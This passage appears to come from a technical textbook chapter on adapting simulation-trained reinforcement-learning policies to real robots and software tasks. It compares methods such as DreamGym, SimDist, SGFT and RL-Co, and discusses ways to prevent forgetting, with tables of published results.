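After the synthetic stage, a developer usually has a trained policy, a critic, a working simulator, and enough access to the real task for perhaps a few thousand actions or an hour on a robot. The developer then has to decide which trained parts to update with the real data. Retraining everything is simplest, but a small dataset then has to correct the errors learned in simulation without damaging what was learned correctly. Several recent methods therefore restrict what the real data can change, or continue training in simulation at the same time.

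### An early result from robotic grasping

James, Wohlhart and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim*, measured how much a small amount of real data can help a robot arm learn to pick assorted objects out of a tray using one camera. An existing system, QT-Opt, had learned this from 580,000 real grasps, collected over months, and succeeded on 87% of attempts with unfamiliar objects. James and colleagues trained the same algorithm in simulation, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 real grasps, which took the robots about a day.

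With domain randomisation, one network normally has to learn both to grasp and to ignore random textures and lighting. RCAN gives the second task to a separate network, which learns to convert a randomised image of a simulated scene into a plain image of the same scene, with uniform colours and fixed light. This network trains only on pairs of simulated images, but it can also convert real photographs because they are similar enough to the random variations it trained on. The grasping policy receives both the plain image and the original.

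In the real stage, the robots collected grasps with the current policy while the simulator kept producing its own, and the grasping network trained on both. The image converter stayed fixed. The table gives success rates in percent. The real tests used objects that appeared in neither stage of training, and each of several robots made 102 attempts.

| Training before the real stage | In simulation | On real robots, before the real stage | After 5,000 more real grasps | After 28,000 more |
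|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation without randomisation | 99 | 21 | 30 | not tested |
| Mild randomisation | 98 | 37 | 85 | not tested |
| Medium randomisation | 98 | 35 | 77 | not tested |
| Heavy randomisation | 98 | 33 | 85 | 92 |
| RCAN | 99 | 70 | 91 | 94 |
| 580,000 real grasps | none | 87 | 85 | 96 |

After fine-tuning on 5,000 real grasps, RCAN exceeded the 87% grasp success rate of a system trained on 580,000 real grasps. It did not match the 96% that system reached after another 28,000 grasps.

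Heavy randomisation trailed RCAN by 37 points before the real stage but by only 6 after 5,000 real grasps. The policy trained without randomisation started 12 points behind heavy randomisation and finished 55 behind. Immediate success on the real task was therefore a poor guide to success after fine-tuning. James and colleagues suggest that randomised training forces a network to learn general visual features, which then adapt quickly. A developer choosing among several policies trained in simulation should compare them after a short real stage, since most of the improvement came within the first 2,000 grasps.

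### Continuing to train the whole policy

The most direct approach is to keep the same learning algorithm, replace the simulator with the real environment, and update every parameter of the policy on the new rollouts. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* with DreamGym, which uses a language model as the simulator.

1. They gathered recorded rollouts from the real environment. For WebShop, 1,600 came from people and 2,000 from a scripted expert and from random exploration.
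2. A strong language model wrote an explanation for every recorded step, describing why the action led to the next state.
3. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to produce first the explanation and then the next state.

At each step of the synthetic stage, the simulator receives the task, the history so far, and a few similar steps from a store of past experience. It reasons about the agent's action, then writes the next state and a reward of 1 if the agent has just completed the task and 0 otherwise. The states are short text lists of what is on a page, without the underlying code. A conversion rule is applied to real pages so that the agent's observations have the same format in both stages.

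The same model also writes new tasks by varying those on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, which is the $p(1-p)$ criterion again. An agent trained entirely in DreamGym succeeded on 63.9% of WebShop tasks. This fell to 57.3% without the new tasks, 59.2% without the store of similar steps, and 55.8% when the simulator did not reason first.

In the real stage, the agents continued training with the same algorithm on 5,000 real transitions, or roughly 500 ten-step rollouts. The comparison agents trained only in the real environment, on 80,000 transitions. Chen, Zhao and colleagues ran this comparison with three models and two algorithms, GRPO and the older PPO, which learns a critic. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, and 165 WebArena tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

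| Environment and model | GRPO, 80,000 real | GRPO, simulator only | GRPO, simulator then 5,000 real | PPO, 80,000 real | PPO, simulator only | PPO, simulator then 5,000 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Llama 3.2 3B | 62.1 | 59.3 | 70.5 | 59.9 | 60.5 | 66.0 |
| WebShop, Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0 | 63.9 | 75.0 | 64.2 | 58.1 | 63.9 |
| WebShop, Qwen 2.5 7B | 66.1 | 68.3 | 72.1 | 68.1 | 65.0 | 73.7 |
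| ALFWorld, Llama 3.2 3B | 65.3 | 62.1 | 65.0 | 47.0 | 40.5 | 49.1 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.9 | 66.3 | 75.9 | 72.9 | 70.8 | 73.3 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.8 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 81.1 | 72.7 | 79.9 |
| WebArena, Llama 3.2 3B | 7.3 | 13.3 | 13.9 | 6.7 | 14.5 | 13.3 |
| WebArena, Llama 3.1 8B | 6.1 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| WebArena, Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.1 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 7.3 | 10.0 | 13.9 |

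On WebShop, the smallest model reached 70.5% with GRPO after both stages, against 62.1% from real training alone, and it used a sixteenth as many real interactions during reinforcement learning. The real-only agents won 3 of the 12 comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld, by at most 1.2 points, although Chen, Zhao and colleagues write that the two-stage agents "consistently" beat them there. The two-stage agents won 15 of all 18 comparisons, with an average lead of 6.0 points on WebShop, 5.8 on WebArena and only 1.4 on ALFWorld, where the more useful result is that they kept up with the real-only agents on so little real practice.

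Fine-tuning on real tasks added an average of 7.7 points on WebShop and 7.0 on ALFWorld (the difference between the simulator-only and two-stage columns). On WebArena it added only 0.4 points, less than one task out of 165, so nearly all of the improvement there came from the simulator.

The paper's claims also differ most from its numbers on WebArena. The text puts the success rate of simulator-trained agents above 30% for every model, but the table lists 9.1% to 14.5%. The abstract's claim that DreamGym beats all the alternatives by over 30% is correct as a relative improvement. For the smallest model with GRPO, this means completing 22 tasks instead of 12. The real-only agents were also at a disadvantage in training, because the researchers could run only four copies of the websites at once and had to restart them by hand. The introduction reports that the two-stage approach improves on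 real-only training by more than 40%, but this is true only on WebArena. The largest relative gain elsewhere is 15%.

The paper's real-data figures also omit the recordings used to train the simulator, which were 3,600 rollouts of WebShop, 5,200 of ALFWorld and 4,800 of WebArena. Its table therefore lists zero real data for the agents that trained only in DreamGym. At ten steps each, the WebShop recordings contain about 36,000 transitions, so the two-stage agent depended on about 41,000 real transitions, roughly half of the comparison agent's 80,000. Recordings are easier to get than live practice, since many already exist and a developer can reuse them for every agent. Fewer recordings may also be enough, as agents passed 50% on WebShop with a simulator trained on only 10,000 transitions.

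Many of the WebArena recordings are successful attempts by the best agents on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Chen, Zhao and colleagues set aside 165 of WebArena's 812 tasks for testing, but don't say whether they removed the leaderboard's recordings of those tasks. If they didn't, the simulator's training data included correct solutions to test tasks.

The most important missing comparison is an agent trained only on 5,000 real transitions. Without it, we can't tell how much of the two-stage result those transitions would have produced alone. A second useful comparison would be an agent that imitates the recordings and then practises on 5,000 real transitions, which is close to how Yang and colleagues trained their web agent. With imitation alone, the smallest model scored only 32.0% on WebShop, but its 61.7% on ALFWorld was 3.3 points below the two-stage GRPO agent. A short period of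 real practice might have closed the ALFWorld gap without a simulator.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues also prove that synthetic training improves a policy in the real environment whenever the gain in the simulator exceeds certain penalties. As in the simulation lemma, the penalty for simulator error grows with the square of the task's effective length. The theorem therefore gives no assurance on long tasks, and the case for DreamGym rests on its test results.

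Continuing to train the whole policy suits software tasks when a program can score and reset them, the agent already succeeds fairly often after synthetic training, and a few thousand real actions do no harm. On robots this often fails, because early updates from a little real data can overwrite skills the policy learned in simulation.

### Correcting only the dynamics

A simulator can model friction inaccurately and still correctly rate a peg halfway into its hole as closer to success than a peg on the table. *Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) bases its method, SimDist, on this difference. SimDist divides the controller into separate networks and uses real data to update only the one that predicts motion.

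The first network, the encoder, compresses the robot's camera images and sensor readings into a short list of numbers, $z_t$. A dynamics model predicts how that list will change over the next few steps if the robot carries out a given sequence of actions. A reward model and a value model score the predicted future. At every step the robot generates hundreds of candidate action sequences, uses these networks to estimate the return from each, and combines the best ones into its next move. Because the robot plans with a learned model of the world, better predictions of motion improve its behaviour without further training of a policy.

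The method has five steps.

1. Train an expert policy in simulation, giving it exact positions that a real robot can't measure. Save its value function and some weaker versions from earlier in its training.
2. Record simulated rollouts that mix the expert, the weaker versions and bursts of random actions. Levy and colleagues recorded 100,000 rollouts for each task with a robot arm, and about 100 million steps for a four-legged robot.
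3. Train all the networks on those recordings.
4. Run the planner on the real robot and record what happens.
5. Update the dynamics model on the real recordings, keep the other networks fixed, and return to step 4.

The loss in step 5 compares the predicted future with the one that the robot actually observed:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{real}}_t = \sum_{i=0}^{T} \big\lVert \hat z_{t+i+1} - E(o_{t+i+1}) \big\rVert^2$$

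where $E$ is the frozen encoder, $o$ is a real observation and $\hat z$ is the prediction. No reward appears in it, so nobody has to score the real attempts. A failed attempt is as useful as a successful one, because both show how the real world responds to an action.

The mistakes in step 2 are essential because a planner searches for actions that the model rates highly, so it will find any situation in which the model is too optimistic. In simulated tests of peg insertion, success was 90% with the full mixture of recordings and 10% with the same number of recordings from the expert alone. Success also depended on the amount of data, with half giving 72% and a tenth giving 6%.

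Levy and colleagues tested the four-legged robot on two surfaces that its simulator did not model well: a pair of Teflon-covered ramps, with slick plastic on the robot's feet, and 5-centimetre memory foam. Using the planner with no real data, the robot crossed the ramps in 0 of 15 attempts and the foam in 5 of 15. After the update, it crossed them in 14 of 15 and 15 of 15. The paper's summary describes the real data as 15 to 30 minutes, although the appendix lists 35.7 minutes for the ramps and 32.1 for the foam. At 50 actions a second, that is about 100,000 actions per surface, which is not a small number of steps despite the short robot time.

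Two established methods for fine-tuning a whole policy, IQL and RLPD, received the same amount of real data. Both started with a policy that crossed the ramps in 3 of 15 attempts, and after fine-tuning, neither policy crossed them at all. On the foam, IQL improved from 4 successes to 6, and RLPD made the robot so unstable that the team did not evaluate the resulting policy.

The update improved the model's predictions, as intended. On a real recording that the model had not trained on, its prediction error fell from 0.076 to 0.019. Before the update, the model predicted firm footing on the Teflon, and afterward it predicted the slip. When Levy and colleagues also updated the encoder, the robot lost its abilities completely, because the reward and value models began receiving inputs unlike any they had trained on. Updating the value model also destroyed skills.

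A second set of tests used a robot arm to insert pegs and screw on table legs. SimDist updated its dynamics model after every 20 real attempts. It typically reached about twice the success rate of the alternatives, and the gap was wider when the parts could start anywhere in a 35-centimetre square instead of a 2-centimetre one. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. Retraining the network that suggests actions to the planner on 20 human demonstrations improved the results further.

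Keeping the value model fixed also limits how good the robot can become, because better predictions of motion stop helping once the value model can't distinguish a good real attempt from an excellent one. SimDist is the right choice when the reality gap is mainly in the physics, real attempts are hard to score, and the robot can fail safely. It also requires a simulator broad enough to supply varied mistakes and a computer fast enough to plan while the robot moves.

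### Keeping the simulator's value function as a guide

A developer without a full model of the world can still reuse the simulator's judgement of progress. In Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning, or SGFT, the real data update the policy, but the value function from the simulator stays fixed and supplies much of the reward. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, replace the ordinary reward $r(s)$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ with

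$$\bar r(s, s') = r(s) + \gamma V_{\text{sim}}(s') - V_{\text{sim}}(s),$$

where $V_{\text{sim}}$ is the value function learned in simulation.

Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 before that, and $\gamma$ is 0.95. With the ordinary reward, the robot can't distinguish useful actions from useless ones before it reaches the goal. The new reward gives it informative feedback on every action, even if it never reaches the goal. For example, a state ten steps from the goal has a simulated value of $0.95^{10}$, or 0.599. From there, moving one step closer earns $0.95 \times 0.630 - 0.599 = 0$, standing still earns −0.030, moving one step away earns −0.058, and covering two steps at once earns +0.032.

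The second change is to have the policy look only $H$ steps ahead. Adding up the new rewards over $H$ steps, with the usual discounting, makes most of the value terms cancel and leaves

$$\gamma^H V_{\text{sim}}(s_H) + \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r(s_t) - V_{\text{sim}}(s_0).$$

The simulator's value function therefore estimates all the rewards after step $H$. If $H$ is 1, the policy only has to learn which action leads to the best next state according to the simulator. As $H$ grows, the policy relies more on real rewards and needs more real data.

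The procedure is easy to add to existing training code.

1. Train a policy in simulation and save its value function.
2. Run the policy on the real robot, and compute the new reward for every transition.
3. Fit a model of the real dynamics to the transitions, and use it to generate extra short rollouts.
4. Update the policy to earn more of the new reward over the next $H$ steps, then return to step 2.

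Yin and colleagues tested this on five tasks for which the simulator was known to be inaccurate. A robot arm hammered a nail that had high and variable friction, inserted a table leg, and pushed a puck, a towel and a soft ball to the edge of a table. The simulation treated the towel and the ball as hard pucks. Without training on the real tasks, every policy trained in simulation did poorly, even with extensive domain randomisation. With SGFT, success reached 100% on hammering and pushing within an hour, and 70% on insertion within two hours. The arm took five actions a second, so an hour is at most 18,000 actions.

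One comparison method used the same new reward but kept the usual long horizon, and it learned less well. The short horizon is therefore part of why SGFT works. Ordinary fine-tuning methods were slower, and their policies became much worse at times during training.

In theory, the method depends on one condition. From any real state, some real action must lead to a next state at least as good as the simulator's value function calls for. Formally, for every state $s$,

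$$\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma V_{\text{sim}}(s')\big] \ge V_{\text{sim}}(s) - r(s),$$

where the average is over what the real environment does after action $a$. Yin and colleagues illustrate it with a motor-driven pendulum that has friction the simulator omits. The simulated policy fails on the real pendulum, but a motor that pushes slightly harder can produce exactly the same motion, so the value function remains a good guide. The condition would fail if the simulator's route to the goal passed through a motion that the real robot can't make with any action.

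When the condition holds, errors in the simulated value function affect the policy much less. An earlier bound on the policy's shortfall multiplies the error by $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma^H)$, which is 99 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 1$. The new bound multiplies it by $\gamma^H$, which is 0.99. This explains how a short horizon can work even when the simulator's values are inaccurate, as long as they rank the states sensibly.

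Levy and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Yin's, later ran SGFT on the arm tasks they used for SimDist. SGFT preserved the robot's skills but needed considerably more real data than SimDist to improve. SimDist also works directly from camera images, whereas SGFT used object positions from markers or colour tracking, and computing its rewards from images remains an open problem. Yin and colleagues say that all the methods they tried took a lot of tuning on the real robot. SGFT best suits a developer who already has working reinforcement-learning code and can measure the state of the real task.

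### Practising in simulation while imitating real demonstrations

All the methods so far need the robot or agent to practise on the real task. When that is too dangerous or slow, people may still be able to demonstrate the task. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents RL-Co, a method developed for this case. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements.

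RL-Co does not end with a separate real stage. Instead, it uses a small set of real demonstrations from the beginning.

1. A person guides the robot through each real task, giving 20 to 50 successful demonstrations.
2. A program replays these in simulation and produces 1,000 simulated demonstrations.
3. The model learns to imitate both sets, drawing simulated examples with probability $\alpha$ and real ones otherwise.
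4. The model practises in simulation with reinforcement learning, while continuing to imitate the real demonstrations.

The loss in step 4 is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{real}}).$$

The first term rewards success in the simulator. The second measures how far the model's actions depart from those in the real demonstrations, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{real}}$, and is weighted by $\beta$. Training therefore favors updates that raise simulated reward without making the model much worse at handling real images.

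Shi and colleagues tested two models, OpenVLA and π0.5, on four tabletop tasks. The table gives real-world success rates, in percent, for models trained to imitate only the real demonstrations, trained to imitate both sets, or trained with the full RL-Co method.

| Task and number of trials | OpenVLA, real only | OpenVLA, both sets | OpenVLA, RL-Co | π0.5, real only | π0.5, both sets | π0.5, RL-Co |
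|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object in a bowl (64) | 6.3 | 23.4 | 57.8 | 71.9 | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Push the named cube (60) | 20.0 | 51.7 | 68.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 18.3 |
| Open a drawer (20) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 65.0 |
| Close a drawer (20) | 10.0 | 85.0 | 95.0 | 35.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 |
| Average | 9.1 | 40.0 | 64.0 | 26.7 | 45.9 | 66.1 |

RL-Co did best on every task with both models. Its margin ranged from 11 more successes out of 20 when π0.5 opened a drawer to one more when it closed the drawer. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so the table doesn't show how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the training.

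Shi and colleagues tested whether the gain came from better simulated data rather than from practice. They trained a policy with reinforcement learning in simulation, recorded about 160,000 of its transitions, and had π0.5 imitate those recordings together with the real demonstrations. π0.5 then succeeded at opening the drawer 20% of the time, compared with 65% for RL-Co. In a similar test on the bowl task, imitation succeeded 75% of the time and RL-Co 81.3%, so direct practice helped there too, but much less.

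Both real and simulated demonstrations were necessary. Without real demonstrations, success on the bowl task was 6.3%. When the model had not first imitated simulated demonstrations, reinforcement learning made almost no progress in more than three million steps. Easy tasks and demonstrations are meant to solve this exploration problem.

RL-Co mainly saves human time. On the drawer-opening task, RL-Co with 20 demonstrations worked better than imitation alone with 200, which took about two working days to collect. Building the simulator took about one day and served all four tasks, while generating data and training took another 11 hours of unattended computing. For one task, RL-Co therefore saves less than a day of human work. If the other three tasks needed as many demonstrations as the drawer, it would save about six days across all four.

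RL-Co's main weakness is that the robot never learns from its own real mistakes. If a drawer sticks in a way that appears neither in the simulator nor in the demonstrations, the robot has no way to learn this during training. On a more precise task, inserting a peg into a hole with 2.5 millimetres of total clearance, RL-Co raised the success rate only from 32.5% to 42.5%, even with 50 real demonstrations.

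### Choosing a method

No experiment compares all of these methods on the same tasks, so their success rates don't show which is best. The choice depends mostly on what the real task can provide. Software tasks often have automatic scoring and quick resets, so it is practical to continue training the whole policy. If a robot can fail safely but its attempts are hard to score, it can still supply the recordings that SimDist needs. If a person has to be present for every attempt, demonstrations may be the best use of that person's time.

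| Method | What the real data change | Real data used | Result | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue training the whole policy (DreamGym) | Every parameter of the policy | 5,000 transitions, plus 3,600 to 5,200 recorded rollouts to build each simulator | 70.5% on WebShop, against 62.1% from 80,000 real transitions | A program can score and reset the real task, and the policy already succeeds fairly often |
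| Continue training on real and simulated attempts (RCAN) | The grasping network, but not the image converter | 5,000 grasps, about a day | From 70% to 91% on unfamiliar objects | The robot can practise for a day with little supervision, and the gap is mainly visual |
| Update only the dynamics model (SimDist) | The network that predicts motion | 32 to 36 minutes of walking | From 0 to 14 of 15 crossings on Teflon, and from 5 to 15 on foam | The physics is wrong, real attempts are hard to score, and failure is safe |
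| Keep the simulator's value function (SGFT) | The policy and a short-range model of the dynamics | One to two hours on the arm | 100% on hammering and pushing, 70% on insertion | The robot can measure its state and score its actions, and the simulator ranks states sensibly |
| Practise in simulation while imitating real demonstrations (RL-Co) | The policy, through imitation | 20 to 50 demonstrations per task | 66.1% on average with π0.5, against 45.9% from imitation of both kinds of data | People can demonstrate the task, but the robot can't practise it |

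## Keeping the skills learned in simulation

SimDist avoids forgetting by keeping all but one of its networks fixed during the real stage. A developer who wants the real data to change the policy itself has to prevent forgetting some other way. When only the real task matters, losing a skill that the task never requires does no harm, but a policy also loses skills that it needs later in the task, often before it has had a chance to use them.

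### How a policy loses skills it still needs

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, divide a task into near states, which the policy reaches easily from the start, and far states, which it reaches only after the near ones. In one of their examples, a simulated arm can already pick up and move an object, but its new task begins with a closed drawer. At first every rollout ends at the drawer, so every update comes from drawer states. Those updates also change parameters that the arm uses to pick things up, and no rollout gets far enough to retrain that skill. Once the arm can open the drawer reliably, it has to relearn how to pick up objects.

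They also demonstrate the interference in a policy with only two parameters, $w$ and $b$. An agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to carry it home. It observes $o = -c$ on the way out and $o = c$ on the way back, and it steps right with probability $\sigma(wo + b)$, where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability (0 becomes 50%, and large negative numbers become nearly 0%). The agent first trains only on the return trip, where it learns to step left.

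Suppose that $c$ is 0.1 and that this training has left $w$ at −0.5 and $b$ at −5. The agent steps right only 0.6% of the time on the way back, which is nearly perfect, but it also nearly always steps left on the way out. Fine-tuning on the outward trip raises $b$ by $\delta$ and lowers $w$ by $c\delta$. The number inside $\sigma$ then rises by $1.01\delta$ on the way out and by $0.99\delta$ on the way back. By the time the agent steps right half the time on the way out, it also steps right 45% of the time on the way back, even though fine-tuning has not included a single return trip. If $c$ were 1, the two changes would cancel on the way back and the agent would forget nothing. In the experiments, smaller values of $c$ also led to more forgetting, as did a longer walk to the apple.

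Wołczyk and colleagues name two situations in which this happens. In a state coverage gap, the policy has mastered the far states but never trained on the near ones, as with the drawer. In an imperfect cloning gap, the policy is a slightly flawed copy of one that could do the whole task. Its small errors add up, so it seldom reaches the far states, and its skill there decays while it corrects those errors. A policy fresh from a simulator often has an imperfect cloning gap. The real arm that As and colleagues trained, for example, got little early practice at carrying because of failed grasps.

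### Retention methods

A retention method adds a loss, or some stored data, that keeps the fine-tuned policy close to what it already did well. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) works on the parameters directly, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EWC}}(\theta) = \sum_i F_i\,(\theta^*_i - \theta_i)^2,$$

where $\theta^*$ holds the parameters from before fine-tuning. The weight $F_i$, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, estimates how much the old behaviour depends on parameter $i$. Parameters that matter little can move freely.

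Behavioural cloning compares actions instead. Before fine-tuning, the developer fills a buffer $\mathcal{B}$ with states from the first stage and records how the old policy, $\pi_*$, acts in each. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{B}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s))\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. Kickstarting uses the same comparison in the states that the current policy visits:

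$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KS}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_\theta}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s))\big].$$

Behavioural cloning and kickstarting suit different gaps because they train on states from different sources. Behavioural cloning can handle a state coverage gap because it keeps training the policy on far states even when no rollout reaches them. Kickstarting fails there because it holds the policy to its old actions in near states, where the old policy never learned what to do. With an imperfect cloning gap, the old policy's actions are roughly right in near states too, so kickstarting works well and needs no stored data.

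| Method | What the developer has to keep | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | The old parameters and their weights | When extra computation is the main constraint | Usually the weakest of the four |
| Behavioural cloning | States from the first stage and the old policy's actions | State coverage gap | Needs data from the far states |
| Kickstarting | The old policy | Imperfect cloning gap | Blocks learning in states that are new to the old policy |
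| Episodic memory | Old transitions, inside the replay buffer | Algorithms that learn from stored data, such as Soft Actor-Critic | Hard to combine with algorithms that learn only from fresh rollouts |

All four can also keep a policy from improving, because they preserve the old behaviour even if it was poor. In many tasks it is hard to tell in which states the old behaviour should be preserved.

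### Three tests

NetHack is a game that generates a new dungeon for every run, so a player can't memorise it. Wołczyk and colleagues started from a policy with about 33 million parameters, trained to imitate a rule-based program on 115 billion transitions. The policy scored 5,218 points and rarely left the first level. Its imitation was imperfect, since the rule-based program goes much deeper.

| Policy | Score | Average dungeon level |
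|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Fine-tuned with no retention method | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuned with EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Before fine-tuning | 5,218 | not listed |
| Fine-tuned with behavioural cloning | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuned with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Ordinary fine-tuning cut the score by nearly 90% and left the policy worse than one trained from scratch. With kickstarting, the same algorithm doubled the score. The runs with a retention method also dropped the usual bonus for varied actions, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. But that change can't explain kickstarting's success, because the EWC run dropped the bonus too and still ended below the starting policy.

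Kickstarting can fail to preserve skills for parts of the game that the policy doesn't reach early in training. One branch of the dungeon is a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban, which gives no immediate reward but unlocks useful equipment. Wołczyk and colleagues saved 200 games at the moment the rule-based program reached the puzzle and had each policy continue from there. The policy trained with behavioural cloning kept its Sokoban skill because its stored data included the puzzle. The kickstarted policy struggled to keep it because its own early rollouts never got that far. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

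Montezuma's Revenge is a video game with a chain of rooms and very rare rewards. In one experiment, a policy first trained only on Room 7 and the rooms after it, then had to play from Room 1. This creates a state coverage gap, because the policy has to get through unfamiliar rooms before it reaches the ones it knows. During ordinary fine-tuning, its success rate in Room 7 fell considerably. The rate began to recover when the policy reached the room again after about 20 million steps, but never returned to its old level. With behavioural cloning or EWC the rate stayed stable, and behavioural cloning also gave the best overall score. In a repeat that began with Room 14 instead of Room 7, behavioural cloning did not prevent the early drop, but the final score was still higher than without it.

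The third test was a simulated robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall, and push an object around a wall, all in one rollout. The policy had already mastered the last two tasks. With ordinary fine-tuning, it learned no faster than a policy trained from scratch. With behavioural cloning, it completed all four tasks 80% of the time. The buffer held 10,000 samples, but 100 were enough to preserve the skills, though performance dropped more at the start.

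Variations on the arm task help predict when forgetting will be severe. When the familiar parts came first, ordinary fine-tuning caused no forgetting and did as well as the retention methods. When one unfamiliar part came before them, fine-tuning lost most of its head start on the familiar parts, and with four it lost all of it. Wołczyk and colleagues also built a sequence in which the new parts were the same as the old ones, except for a constant added to every observation. A shift of 0.01 caused no forgetting, 0.1 caused some, and 1 erased the old skill. A reality gap is also a shift in observations, so even a policy that practised the right task in simulation is at risk of forgetting it. Larger networks did not reliably help, though they tried only small sizes.

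### The downward spiral between critic and policy

Forgetting can also begin in the critic. Robot algorithms such as Soft Actor-Critic move the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly, so an error in the critic becomes an error in the policy. As and colleagues studied this in their training runs on the arm, the four-legged robot and the race car.

Suppose the simulator gives a car's tyres slightly too much grip. The critic learns to rate late braking highly, which is wrong on the real track. If the policy updates before the critic's estimates are corrected, the car brakes even later and slides into situations that were rare in simulation. The critic's estimates are even worse there, and the next update relies on them. This is what As and colleagues call a downward spiral. They reproduced it by training a simulated car and then slightly changing the physics. While performance fell,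 the critic came to overestimate the value of most new actions, but in a stable run its errors stayed close to zero.

Their analysis asks how wrong a policy update can be when the critic is out of date. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters after one update, and $\theta^{\text{eq}}$ the parameters it would have reached with a critic that had fully adapted to the new data. Then, approximately,

$$\lVert \theta - \theta^{\text{eq}} \rVert \;\le\; \beta_\pi \,\lVert C \rVert\, q^{M}\, \lVert e \rVert .$$

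- $e$ is the critic's error, the distance between its current parameters and the ones that would fit the current data and policy.
- $q$ is the largest share of that error that can survive one critic update. It has to be below 1.
- $M$ is the number of critic updates before each policy update, so at most $q^M$ of the error is left when the policy moves.
- $C$ measures how strongly a mistake in the critic changes the direction of the policy update.
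- $\beta_\pi$ is the policy's learning rate, which sets the size of the update.

The error $e$ has three sources. Some is left over from earlier updates. New data add to it at the end of every rollout by changing what the critic should have learned. The rest comes from changes to the policy, which change the values the critic has to estimate. The last two sources create the spiral, because a bad policy update produces unfamiliar data and a new target for the critic, which raise $e$ before the next update.

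If $q$ is 0.9, one critic update leaves 90% of the error and 20 updates leave 12%. Lowering the policy's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00001 divides the bound by another 30, so the two changes together shrink it about 220-fold. If $q$ is 0.99, 20 updates still leave 82% of the error, and nearly all of the reduction in the bound comes from the smaller learning rate. The bound also assumes that the critic is already close to its target, which is least true just after the move to the real robot. It is therefore more useful for explaining why the remedies work than for predicting how well they will work, and the runs on the robots are stronger evidence.

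### Settings that kept real robots stable

The first remedy is retained replay, which keeps old transitions in the training data so that the data change gradually. Each batch mixes old and new transitions, and the share of new ones, $\alpha$, starts at 0.5 and rises to 1. The old data should be phased out because simulated transitions follow the wrong physics. When As and colleagues kept the simulator's data and raised $\alpha$ to 1 over five rollouts, learning was faster and more stable. Starting with $\alpha$ at 0.9 instead of 0.1 gave better results sooner but made the run less stable.

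Their main replay experiment on the robots used a different source of old data. Each robot went through four training trials in a row, and each trial after the first could reuse the real transitions from the earlier ones. All three robots learned faster and more reliably as the stored data accumulated, so the data from failed real-world runs is worth keeping.

If the old data wasn't kept, the alternative is a warm start. The policy from simulation runs on the real robot without updates, and its transitions fill the buffer before learning begins. The arm and the four-legged robot collected 5,000 transitions this way, and the car collected 1,250, about 21 seconds of driving.

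The last remedy is to update the policy more slowly than the critic. The policy updates once for every 20 critic updates, at a learning rate of 0.00001. With 1,250 critic updates after each rollout, the policy changes only about 62 times before the next rollout.

| Remedy | Robot arm | Four-legged robot | Race car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing data from earlier real trials | Helped | Helped | Helped |
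| Warm start | Not needed | Prevented a marked drop | Prevented a marked drop |
| Slower policy updates | Essential | Essential | Essential |

The slower policy updates mattered most. Without them, training did not improve any of the robots, even after a warm start. With them, the arm reached an almost perfect success rate after roughly ten minutes of training, including resets. In their test, As and colleagues changed the update frequency and the learning rate together, so the results don't show which did more. If a developer can change only one and the critic adapts slowly, the arithmetic above favours changing the learning rate.

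Each setting ran with three random seeds. For the walking result, As and colleagues limited the speeds the robot practised in simulation so that it would have something left to learn, because a policy trained without the limit in 8,192 simulators had already transferred well. The need for a warm start on that robot may partly reflect this limit.

### Why language models seem to forget less

Reinforcement learning on language models usually causes much milder forgetting. Xi and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model to convergence in one text environment, continued in a second with no retention data from the first, and then tested it again in the first. They did this for all 20 ordered pairs of their five environments. The table gives the change in score on the first environment, in points.

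| Trained first (score at that point) | Then WebShop | Then SearchQA | Then TextCraft | Then ALFWorld | Then BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (86.50) | | −1.42 | −0.18 | −0.51 | −0.12 |
| SearchQA (46.12) | +0.04 | | +0.07 | −3.20 | −0.68 |
| TextCraft (80.88) | −3.88 | −9.25 | | −4.38 | −6.00 |
| ALFWorld (92.00) | −4.25 | −1.37 | −0.81 | | −6.44 |
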